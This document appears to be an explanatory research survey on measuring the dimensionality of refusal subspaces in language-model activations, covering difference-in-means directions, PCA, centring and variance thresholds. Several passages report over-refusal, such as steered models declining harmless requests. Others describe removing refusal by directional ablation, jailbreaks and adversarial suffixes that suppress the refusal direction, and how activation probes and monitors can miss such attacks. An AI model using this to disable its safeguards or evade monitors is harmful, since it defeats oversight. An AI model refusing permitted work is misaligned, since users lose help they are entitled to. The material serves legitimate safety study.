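# Spectral and effective-rank measures of refusal activation subspaces in language models

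## What is counted when refusal is said to have a dimension

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or violence. The refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". As a model processes a prompt, it computes activations, which are long vectors of numbers. On average, these vectors differ between requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The dimension of refusal is roughly the number of independent directions that this difference occupies. Published figures range from one to dozens, and much of the gap arises because researchers count different things under the same name.

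### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model cuts a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as a fixed vector for that token. Each layer takes the sum as input and adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step. An activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 coordinates.

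A model produces a separate activation at each layer and token position, so a study of refusal has to choose which ones to analyze. Many studies use the last few tokens before the answer begins, where the chat template (the fixed text that software adds around the user's message) ends the user's turn and starts the model's. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

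The comparison also needs two sets of prompts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful instructions from published safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. One of the harmful items asks for a guide to cheating in online exams; one of the harmless items asks for two benefits of going to college. At each layer and position they averaged the activations of each set and subtracted:

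r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This difference in means is the refusal direction. If the harmful activations averaged (5, 2) and the harmless ones (2, −2), r would be (3, 4). Its direction gives the line along which the two averages differ, and its length, 5, is the distance between them. Anything else that separates the two sets, such as a difference in topic or phrasing, also goes into r. Arditi and colleagues concede that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

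An average discards the variation among prompts. To keep it, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracts the harmless mean from each harmful activation and stacks the results into a matrix with one row per prompt. The rows average to exactly r but vary around it. Most dimension counts start from a matrix roughly like this one.

### Principal components and the spectrum

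Principal component analysis (PCA) describes how a set of activations is scattered. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Take four activations with two coordinates each: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their mean is (0, 0), and the variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is 2.5 along either coordinate. The first component is the rising diagonal, where the two outermost points lie, with a variance of 4. The second is the falling diagonal, with a variance of 1.

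Those two numbers, 4 and 1, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which here has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in the other two. An eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its component. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance (4 + 1 = 2.5 + 2.5), so the first component accounts for 80% of it.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same result by factoring the data matrix itself. For these four rows, the singular values are 4 and 2. Squaring them and dividing by the number of rows gives the eigenvalues, 16/4 = 4 and 4/4 = 1. The two methods agree because the example has a mean of zero. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) notes that PCA subtracts the mean before decomposing and a plain SVD does not.

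The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. It summarizes the shape of the cloud, which nobody can view directly in thousands of coordinates. The cloud is close to a line if one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, and has no preferred direction if hundreds are similar in size.

An eigenvalue is large when prompts differ a lot along some direction, though, whether or not the difference has to do with refusal. In an early example, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) applied PCA to the change in a middle-layer activation when a harmful request was wrapped in a jailbreak, a rewording that gets past refusal. On the first two components, these changes clustered by type of jailbreak. The vectors for the various types still had a good deal in common, and subtracting the vector for one type restored refusal against others. The leading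 components showed how the jailbreaks differed, but restoring refusal did not rely on those differences.

### The one-direction result

The claim that started the counting did not come from a spectrum. For each model, Arditi and colleagues chose one difference-in-means vector from the candidates at all layers and template positions, using a separate set of validation prompts, and then tested it by changing activations while the model ran. Directional ablation deletes the part of an activation h that lies along the direction:

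h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. With r = (3, 4), r̂ is (0.6, 0.8); an activation of (5, 5) has a component of 7 along it, and ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has none. Activation addition does the opposite and adds r to h.

They ran both tests on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Under ablation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. Under addition, they refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The models mostly kept their other abilities. When the group built the ablation into the weights, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each family. They concluded from these results that a one-dimensional subspace mediates refusal.

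The effect was less uniform on a second benchmark, where Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) but only 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. Later work, including *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025), disputes that one direction fully accounts for refusal.

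### Spread, distinct directions and control

The dimension of refusal can mean three things: how widely the activations spread, how many distinct refusal directions different sets of prompts yield, or how many directions must change before the behaviour does. A spectrum of activations measures only the spread, while ablation and addition provide evidence about how many directions control the behaviour.

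A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an activation has 301 coordinates. The first is +1 on every harmful prompt and −1 on every harmless one, and the model refuses exactly when the first coordinate is positive. The other 300 track topic, length, tone and so on, and vary independently with a variance of 1 and the same distribution for both kinds of prompt. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the first coordinate also has a variance of 1, so all 301 eigenvalues are equal. Reaching 95% of the variance takes 286 components, and the coordinate that decides refusal accounts for only a third of one percent of the variance. Yet the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is (2, 0, 0, …), a single direction, and changing that one coordinate is enough to control refusal.

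Now suppose the harmful prompts fall into eleven categories, and each category also raises its own topic coordinate by 2. The refusal direction for the first category becomes (2, 2, 0, 0, …), for the second (2, 0, 2, 0, …), and so on. The cosine similarity of any two of these directions (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths) is 4/8 = 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. The same model now has hundreds of axes of variation, eleven distinct refusal directions and one control axis.

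Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven categories of prompt, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them had much the same effect. Gemma then refused at least 92% of the harmful test prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, up from 50% of each. A model pushed that hard refuses nearly everything, so similar refusal rates are weak evidence that the directions work alike, but Joad and colleagues describe the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts at weaker settings. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced safety warnings, while others produced terse statements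 of confusion or reminders that the model is not human.

Ablating the safety direction worked less cleanly, leaving refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a sign of further refusal components. They may be right, but the invented case produces the same pattern with a single control axis. Ablating the first category's direction there lowers the deciding coordinate of an average first-category prompt from +1 to −0.5, so the model stops refusing. For an average second-category prompt, the coordinate drops only to +0.5, and the model still refuses. Refusal that remains after ablation could therefore come from a second mechanism, or from a single control axis that the ablated direction only partly matched.

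Not all studies find distinct directions. The 2025 paper *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* stacks the directions of classifiers for different kinds of harm and reports that one component covers 95% of their variance in all but one layer of the model. By comparison, the first component of eleven unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would cover only 55%. The two results rest on different prompts and extraction methods, and the harm classifiers track what a request is about, which may not match how the model responds to it.

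A few directions can hold most of the variance in a model's activations without having most of the control over its output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied ordinary text rather than refusals. In the final layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, two directions carry 90% of the variance. Quemy shifted activations by the same distance along various directions and measured how much the predicted next-word probabilities changed. The eight directions of highest variance changed them by 0.12 nats (a unit of divergence between distributions) on average, eight random directions by 0.56, and eight directions chosen for their effect on the output by 6.0. Quemy concludes that dimension depends on the question asked and is not a property of the activations. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) likewise finds 90% of the variance after GPT-2's third block in 2 of 768 dimensions,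 and almost no correlation between high-variance directions and those that predict the output.

Even two measures of spread can give different counts for the same spectrum. For the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Quemy reports a participation ratio (a soft count of the directions that carry variance) of 19, while reaching 90% of the variance takes 723 of the 3,584 components.

The variance along a direction corresponds more closely to its control over refusal when the matrix isolates the relevant differences. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) decomposes the shift that safety training causes in a model's activations, which should remove much of the variation in topic. The spectrum has one dominant direction and a long tail of smaller ones, and the dominant direction predicts refusal.

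The number of directions that can control refusal also differs from the number needed to control it. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones, sets of all non-negative combinations of a few perpendicular vectors, in which every direction works as a refusal direction. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Any single direction in such a cone is enough to control refusal, so the cone's dimension measures the range of directions available. Wang and colleagues count the directions needed, which they call the steering dimensionality, and find that it is one for safety refusals.

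### Why the number matters

Companies already monitor activations for signs of misuse, usually with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe computes the dot product of the activation with one learned direction and compares it with a threshold. Google has deployed probes in Gemini because, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), current methods of training models to reject harmful queries are not robust enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score a model's output as it is generated. A single linear probe suffices if the harms it is meant to detect share a direction; otherwise, a probe trained on some of them may miss the rest.

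Probes have had mixed results so far. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, and these failed to generalise to long ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests kept similar accuracy on successor models whose safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. However, those probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful.

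A monitor can also miss a jailbreak if it tracks only the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix, an optimised string of near-gibberish, to harmful requests given to Qwen 1.8B, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless prompts. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a harmfulness direction, read at the instruction, from a refusal direction, read at the tokens after it. Monitoring the harmfulness direction may work better, because a model can still represent a request as harmful under a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal.

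For defences, the count indicates how much there is to protect. If training hardens only one direction, an attacker can still target any others that work independently. Defences can also change what is being counted. Latent adversarial training, for example, perturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to withstand such changes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B still refused 20% of 520 test prompts after ablation of its own refusal direction, but only 11% after ablation of the direction from a copy trained this way. The training apparently produced a cleaner refusal direction, which may not be what a defender wants.

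The same geometry limits attempts to reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines safe requests that look dangerous. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that one direction in Llama 3.1 8B largely controls the refusal of harmful requests, while the over-refusal directions differ between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction therefore reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones.

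Finally, people use the count to judge how brittle refusal is. Arditi and colleagues took the success of such a simple intervention as evidence that current safety training is fragile. Labunets offers a partial explanation. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same token, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in similar directions. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which would be 5/4 = 1.25 for the four-point example above. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings went with a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction then removed less of the refusal. Labunets's evidence comes from that one model, and some of it from fine-tuning on synthetic refusals.

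## Which activations go into the matrix, and whether the mean is removed

Researchers who measure a refusal or safety subspace decompose different matrices. The rows may be differences between activations on different prompts, single activations, or directions already averaged over many prompts. Many researchers also subtract the mean row first, which can remove the refusal direction from the data. In the worked example below, which uses one model and one set of prompts, these choices alone change the participation ratio (the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares) from about 8 to 100.

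### The matrices in use

Wang and colleagues subtract the last-token activation of a harmless prompt from that of a harmful one and stack the differences, one row per pair. They also build pairs by having the model answer the same harmless query twice, once refusing and once agreeing. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a study of removing backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training), uses harmful requests on both sides of each pair. It matches 100 responses that refuse with 100 that comply with a different harmful prompt from the same subcategory, and averages the activations over the words of each response. The difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt reflects both the harm in the request and the model's refusal of it, whereas two responses to similarly harmful requests differ mainly in whether the model refused.

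Labunets subtracts the harmless mean from the harmful activations, so the matrix includes the average of the harmless prompts but not their variation. Wei, Wu and Sun (2026), in *ReGA*, describe a monitor for harmful prompts and conversations. They pool safe and harmful activations from the model's middle layer, subtract the overall mean and keep the top 8 to 64 principal components. Maskey and colleagues analyse refused prompts alone and count the components needed to explain 80% of the variance in each layer.

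Other matrices hold directions rather than activations. Joad and colleagues compute one difference in means per category of prompt, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* stacks the weight vectors of its classifiers. A matrix can also combine directions from different layers. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* decomposes a linear map fitted to the shift that safety training produces in activations. Each singular value of such a map measures how far the activations move per unit of input along a direction. It does not depend on how much prompts vary along that direction, so a direction can still rank first even if few prompts have a large component along it.

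### The second moment of each matrix

Let H be the covariance matrix of the harmful activations, B that of the harmless ones, and r the refusal direction at its full length. The second moment of a matrix is the average of xx′ over its rows x, where xx′ is the square array of products between all the coordinates of x. Without centring, the eigenvalues of the second moment are the spectrum. As *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) notes for data in general, centring subtracts only the product of the mean with itself, so

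second moment = covariance + (mean)(mean)′

When the mean is r, the extra term is rr′. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of r, and the corresponding eigenvector lies along r.

H and B are the covariances of the harmful and harmless activations, and r is the difference between their means. When harmful and harmless activations are paired at random and subtracted, they vary independently, so their covariances add and the second moment of the differences is H + B + rr′. Subtracting the harmless mean instead of individual harmless activations removes B, leaving H + rr′. In pooled data with equal numbers of each class, the class means lie r/2 to either side of the overall mean and each contributes (r/2)(r/2)′, so the centred second moment is (H + B)/2 + rr′/4. For harmful activations alone, centred on their own mean, it is H.

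Suppose r has a squared length of 100, and each class has a variance of 2 along each of 100 perpendicular axes, one of which points along r. Harmful activations minus the harmless mean then have one eigenvalue of 100 + 2 = 102 and 99 eigenvalues of 2. Their participation ratio is 300²/(102² + 99 × 2²) = 90,000/10,800 = 8.3. The same calculation gives the other counts.

| Rows of the matrix | Second moment | Eigenvalue along r | Other 99 eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
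|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activations minus harmless mean, uncentred | H + rr′ | 102 | 2 | 8.3 |
| Random pair differences, uncentred | H + B + rr′ | 104 | 4 | 20 |
| Pooled activations, equal classes, centred | (H + B)/2 + rr′/4 | 27 | 2 | 45 |
| Random pair differences, centred | H + B | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Harmful activations alone, centred | H | 2 | 2 | 100 |

The dimension count rises as the refusal direction r contributes less relative to the variation among prompts. The contribution of r is 50 times the variance on any other axis for harmful activations minus the harmless mean, 25 times for random pairs, 12.5 times for pooled data, and zero for centred pairs. Two teams could therefore correctly report 8 and 45 dimensions from the same activations if they built their matrices differently.

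Pooled counts also depend on the mix of prompts. If a share p of them is harmful, the last term becomes p(1 − p)rr′. With one harmful prompt in ten, the contribution of r falls from 25 to 9, and the participation ratio rises from 45 to 84.

PCA finds the directions of greatest total variance, although Wei and colleagues justify using it on the grounds that it finds those that best discriminate safe from harmful inputs. The direction r therefore comes first only if the data vary more along it than along any other direction. If one topic axis in the example has a variance of 40 in each class, it ranks above r in pooled data (40 to 27), but r still ranks first in uncentred random pairs (104 to 80) and in harmful activations minus the harmless mean (102 to 40). The monitor still works well. A random harmful prompt scores above a random safe one about 97.5% of the time, and keeping dozens of components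 makes it likely that r is among them. But the 8 to 64 dimensions were chosen for a detector and do not measure how many dimensions refusal has.

Analyzing only refused prompts has a more basic limit, since H offers no comparison with prompts that the model answers. Maskey and colleagues find that mistaken refusals need substantially more components than justified ones throughout the middle layers and suggest that a few directions may not capture over-refusal. The larger count could also come from more varied prompts, because the over-refusals span several tasks.

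### What centring removes

The refusal direction r is the mean of the pair differences, so centring the matrix of differences subtracts r from every row. The count of 100 in the table therefore reflects only how the differences vary around r.

The effect also appears in real activations, although the clearest case does not concern refusal. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the programmer bamdad tested an open-source library that extracts concept directions from pairs of prompts. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and only the negative prompt changed. A constant prompt adds no variance, so the centred differences should vary exactly as the negatives do. At every layer, the first component of the centred differences had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first component of the negatives, and it was almost unrelated to oceans. Its split-half stability was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared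 with 0.98 for the difference in means.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an idealised case in which every positive example equals its negative plus one fixed vector, r. The mean difference recovers r exactly, but PCA may not. Every row of the matrix of pair differences is r, so the uncentred matrix has rank one, and centring makes every row zero and leaves no spectrum. Centred PCA can still return a direction close to r if pairs differ in how strongly they express refusal, because the differences then vary along r.

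This matters for the three methods Wang and colleagues use to extract steering directions. For a single direction, k-means clustering returns the average of the differences, which is r. SVD without centring returns a direction close to r if r is long enough, and PCA returns the direction of greatest variation around r. So a "one-dimensional subspace" can be a different line under each method. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* avoids the problem by explicitly including the mean direction in its refusal subspace and adding three singular vectors of the pair differences. It fixed the total at four dimensions before the later experiments.

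Labunets uses both centred and uncentred matrices. The stable ranks of about 1 to 3, for 60 harmful prompts, come from the uncentred matrix, and Labunets takes them as genuine concentration because they are far below 60. In the worked example, an uncentred matrix has a stable rank of 300/102 = 2.9, even though the prompts vary equally along 100 axes. When r dominates, the uncentred stable rank is roughly one plus the total variance divided by the squared length of r, here 1 + 200/100 = 3. It mostly measures how widely the prompts scatter compared with the length of r, and depends little on how many axes they scatter along.

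That complicates Labunets's finding that varied refusal openings go with higher stable rank and weaker ablation. A shorter refusal direction would raise the stable rank without adding any dimension, and might also make ablation less effective. To compare subspaces, however, Labunets centres the matrix and defines the refusal subspace as r plus the span of the remaining variation.

A method's name can mislead about whether the mean is removed. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models, offers "Center PCA" and "Diff PCA". Center PCA subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving plus and minus half the difference. These vectors average zero, so further centring removes nothing, and the spectrum is that of the uncentred differences, divided by four. Diff PCA takes the differences themselves, and a standard PCA routine then subtracts their mean, r. In the worked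 example, Center PCA would give a participation ratio of 20 and Diff PCA 100.

### Pair order in representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) find directions for concepts such as honesty and harmfulness from pairs of activations. They subtract one activation in each pair from the other, scale the differences to a common length and run PCA on them. The first component becomes the "reading vector", and labels determine which direction along it corresponds to more of the concept. They typically use between 5 and 128 pairs. Later work, including ReGA, draws on this method.

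For behaviours such as honesty, every other difference is multiplied by −1. This leaves the second moment unchanged, because (−d)(−d)′ = dd′ for each difference d, but brings the mean of the rows close to zero. Centring then removes almost nothing and preserves the direction of interest.

For concepts, they pair stimuli at random by default, without using labels. In a balanced set, about half of the pairs hold two examples of the same kind, and the other half hold one of each, in either order. The second moment of the differences is H + B + rr′/2, twice the covariance of the pooled data. Doubling doesn't change the participation ratio, so in the worked example it would again be 45 before any rescaling of the rows.

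How much the order matters depends on whether the software centres the differences. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), adapted from the project's repository, subtracts the mean before PCA. Zou and colleagues paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and extracted a harmfulness direction from Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. The direction classified more than 90% of held-out instructions correctly, even under jailbreaks. If every difference had run from harmless to harmful, centring would have removed the mean contrast, so the high accuracy suggests that the order was mixed or the mean was not subtracted.

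Later papers make the reversal explicit. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reverses half of its 4,000 difference vectors, so that the first component separates two opposed groups. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random. Random signs rarely balance exactly, but centring removes on average only 1/n of rr′ for n pairs, or less than 2% for 64 pairs.

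### Matched and random pairs

Harmful and harmless prompts chosen at random also differ in topic, length and phrasing, so *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has a similar topic and sentence structure. For example, it pairs a request for a strategy to hack into a government database with a request for a strategy to secure it.

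Let C be the covariance between the two members of a pair. Their difference has covariance H + B − C − C′. C is zero for random pairs, but for matched pairs it contains the variation that the two prompts share, which the subtraction removes.

Suppose the activations in each pair of the worked example correlate at 0.75 on every axis. C is then 1.5 per axis, and the variance of the differences falls from 4 to 1. The uncentred participation ratio drops from 20 to 3.9, but the centred ratio stays at 100 because the variance shrinks equally on every axis. If matching instead cancels all the variation on 80 topic axes and none on the other 20, which include r, the uncentred ratio is 2.9 and the centred ratio is 20. The example holds r fixed, but in practice matching can also change r, because it removes average differences in topic between the two classes.

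Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compare refusals of questions whose answers the model cannot know with refusals of unsafe requests. They use sets of four matched prompts, with one refused prompt of each type and a control for each that the model should answer. In an example from their instructions for writing controls, the refused prompts ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel and of a named neighbour, and the controls ask for those of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. From 600 candidate pairs, they kept 213 sets in which all six test models (three open chat models and a further-trained copy of each) refused and answered as intended.

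Similar wording alone produces similar activations, so Son and colleagues compared the two refused prompts in each set with the two controls, which the model answers. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine was 0.898 between the refused prompts and 0.938 between the controls. The refused prompts were less alike than the controls at every layer in all six models, so the group concludes that shared templates do not explain the similarity of the refusals. A raw cosine of 0.9 is still weak evidence of a shared direction, because two prompts the model answers can be even closer. Subtracting the controls gives better evidence.

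The direction for each type of refusal is the average difference in activations between refused prompts and controls. At the layer where the two directions agreed best, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. The cosine was 0.78 and 0.72 in two newer models, and 0.76 in one of those two on a separate collection of 125 matched examples.

Son and colleagues then scaled each direction to length 1 and split it into a shared part, along the line midway between the two directions, and a perpendicular remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths equal √((1 + c)/2) and √((1 − c)/2), where c is the cosine between the two directions, so they add no evidence beyond the cosine. Two perpendicular directions would still have a shared part of length 0.71. The shared part accounts for 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length.

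An independent check with classifiers shows that the directions are not interchangeable. Classifiers trained to separate safety refusals from their controls reached 80% to 86% accuracy on knowledge refusals, but those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. The choice of layer also matters, because the component that distinguishes knowledge refusals in the final layer is almost absent from most earlier layers. A matrix built from a middle layer would largely miss it.

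Matching cannot cancel a change that every edit makes. In the phone-number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, and the instructions for writing controls favour public institutions for both types of refusal, so some of the shared direction may represent that replacement. The replacement is unlikely to explain all of the shared direction, because adding either direction to the activations of control prompts generally made the models refuse more often, though the effect was much weaker in Gemma than in Llama.

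### Stacks of directions across categories and layers

Each row in a stack of category directions is computed from averages, which removes most of the variation among individual prompts before the decomposition. Errors in estimating the averages add some spread. The effective rank also can't exceed the number of rows. Eleven unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.5, roughly the pattern that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B, have one eigenvalue of 6 and ten of 0.5, up to a constant factor. Their participation ratio is 121/38.5 = 3.1. Centring removes their shared component and leaves ten equal eigenvalues, which raises the participation ratio to 10, the maximum for eleven centred rows.

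The subconcept study's count of one, at a threshold of 95% of the variance, measures how similar its classifiers are, not how many harm-related directions the activations contain. When the study removed the original classifier directions from the activations and trained new classifiers, these also lay close to a single line, perpendicular to the original one. The count for the new classifiers was also one in every layer, at a lower threshold of 84%.

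Stacking refusal directions from different layers can produce a high-rank matrix even if refusal is one-dimensional in each layer. For example, if four layers each have one refusal direction, and these directions are perpendicular to one another, the stacked matrix has rank four.

An informal replication of the single-direction experiments on small open models computed one difference in means per layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from the middle and late layers were closely aligned, while in Llama 3.2 1B the similarity fell quickly as the layers got farther apart. Ablating the best single direction in the 1B model produced a compliance score of 21%, and ablating the span of four directions from neighbouring layers raised it to 36%. The replication describes refusal in this model as a low-rank subspace. But each layer contributed only one vector, so these vectors could not reveal a second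 dimension within any layer. The higher score could equally reflect several refusal directions in each layer or a single direction that changes from one layer to the next.

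## Counting components up to an explained-variance threshold

Several studies of refusal report its dimension as the number of principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 80% or 95%. Suppose the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ, from largest to smallest, and the chosen share is τ. The explained-variance count is then

k(τ) = the smallest r for which (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ) ≥ τ

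Researchers who start from singular values square them before adding them up. In the earlier four-point example, where the first component explains 80% of the variance, the count is 1 at any threshold up to 80% and 2 at any higher one. Some papers call this count the "effective rank", but that name also refers to other measures.

### The threshold and the tail of the spectrum

A count of 1 means only that the first component's share of the variance reaches the threshold. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 96 and the remaining eigenvalues sum to 4. At a threshold of 95%, the count is 1 however that 4 is distributed. At 97%, the remaining components must supply 1 more unit of variance, so the count is 2 if they have four eigenvalues of 1 and 101 if they have 400 eigenvalues of 0.01.

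The next table gives the count for three other spectra at five thresholds. The first has one dominant direction and a flat tail. The other two each have 100 eigenvalues, with the kth proportional to 1/k in one and 1/k² in the other.

| Spectrum | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eigenvalue of 100, a hundred of 1 | 1 | 61 | 81 | 91 | 99 |
| 1/i, for i from 1 to 100 | 8 | 36 | 60 | 78 | 95 |
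| 1/i², for i from 1 to 100 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 38 |

The first spectrum has fewer dimensions than the second at the 50% threshold, but more at every higher threshold in the table. Which of two sets of activations has the higher dimension can therefore depend on the threshold. The threshold is a convention, and no fact about refusal makes 95% a better choice than 80%.

As with the participation ratio, the count cannot exceed the number of rows, or one less than that if the rows are centred. The count also doesn't depend on overall size, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same number leaves all the shares unchanged. So a tiny difference between two sets of activations can have the same count as a huge one.

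### The shift that safety training produces

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* applies the count to the changes that safety training makes in Llama 3.1 8B. Half the training data was harmful requests, reworded with various published jailbreak methods, and half was harmless requests. One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example responses, and another by direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two responses. Training lowered the average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much responses help with harmful requests, from 0.65 to 0.05.

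For each layer, the study compares the activation at the first generated token before and after training. It fits a matrix W and a constant vector b so that Wx + b predicts the new activation from the old activation x as closely as possible. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so the study computes the singular values of W − I and counts how many of the largest are needed for their squares to add up to each of several explained-variance thresholds.

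The constant b has the same effect as centring. If training added one fixed vector to every activation, b would equal that vector and W − I would be zero. The count therefore covers only the part of the shift that depends on the prompt. Refusal should still appear in W, because a shift that affects only harmful prompts depends on the prompt.

With supervised training, the count is 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold tried. It then rises, peaks around layer 20 of 32 and returns to 1 in the final layer. With preference training, it keeps rising through the final layer. The study suggests that preference data lead to more varied outputs, which would need more directions in the last layers. This would fit Labunets's finding that varied refusal openings occur with a higher stable rank, but neither study tests the explanation on the other's models.

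The component count doesn't measure the size of a shift, so a large new shift along a single direction and a negligible one would both give a count of 1. The count of 1 in the early layers therefore can't alone support the study's interpretation that safety training neither adds nor strengthens directions there. The singular values would show whether the shift was large or negligible.

Components beyond the threshold can still carry information about refusal. The study tested how well single directions predicted whether the model would refuse. In the later layers, the first component of the shift predicted refusal about as well as a probe vector in the style of Arditi and colleagues. In the early layers the probe did better, even though one component was enough to reach the threshold there. The study then searched the first 100 components of each layer for the most accurate one. These components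 came much closer to the probe's accuracy, yet they were almost perpendicular to the probe. The best of 100 components can score well by chance, but the same search over components of the trained model's activations, rather than of the shift, failed to find good predictors.

Some of the smaller components also respond to recognisable features of jailbreaks. The study traced contributions back to the input words and found that the second component of layer 14 responded most to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and the fifth to fragments of the name "ChatGPT". For one handwritten jailbreak prompt, it estimated how much each component contributed to the dominant component of layer 25. The first component of layer 14 scored 0.517, while the second, fifth and sixth scored between −0.108 and 0.094. The smaller components matter less for this prompt, but a low explained-variance threshold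 would drop them entirely.

### Stacks of harm probes

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier count of one for harm classifiers comes from this study. Each probe separates one kind of harmful request, such as employment scams or weapons, from ordinary requests. They trained each probe on the activations at every token of only ten harmful prompts and ten safe prompts from Alpaca. They used the attention output instead of the residual stream because the probes worked slightly better there.

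The stack has 55 weight vectors, so the count could have been as high as 55, but at a 95% threshold it was 1 in nearly every layer. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the first component's share of the variance equals their average squared cosine with it. A share of 95% then corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.975, or an angle of about 13 degrees. On Qwen2 7B, the count was 1 only at lower thresholds, so the probes agreed less closely.

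The agreement is striking for topics as different as weapons and tax planning, but it could have more than one cause. The model may represent many harms along one direction. The probes may also have learned what distinguishes one dataset of prompts from another, and because they share a small harmless baseline, their directions are more alike even if the model has no common representation of harm.

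Shah and colleagues also tested the 55 probes on two new datasets, HarmBench (harmful requests) and GSM8K (school maths problems), flagging a prompt if any probe did. Average accuracy was 0.65, down from 0.90 on held-out data from the original sources. In Llama, the drop came mostly from the earliest and latest layers, where the probes tended to classify harmful requests as safe. At least in those layers, the shared direction seems to depend on features of the training prompts that other harmful requests lack.

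The small differences among the probes do not follow the type of harm. Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader categories, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The average was 0.0003, and no layer scored above 0.072. The leftover variance could be noise from training each probe on so few prompts, or reflect some other feature of the prompts.

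Shah and colleagues trained a second set of probes after deleting the first probes' directions from the activations. If each first direction had held all the information, the second probes should have done no better than guessing. Instead, their average accuracy was about 0.87, only slightly below the first probes' 0.90. They scored harmful examples above harmless ones about 96% of the time, down from 97% for the first probes.

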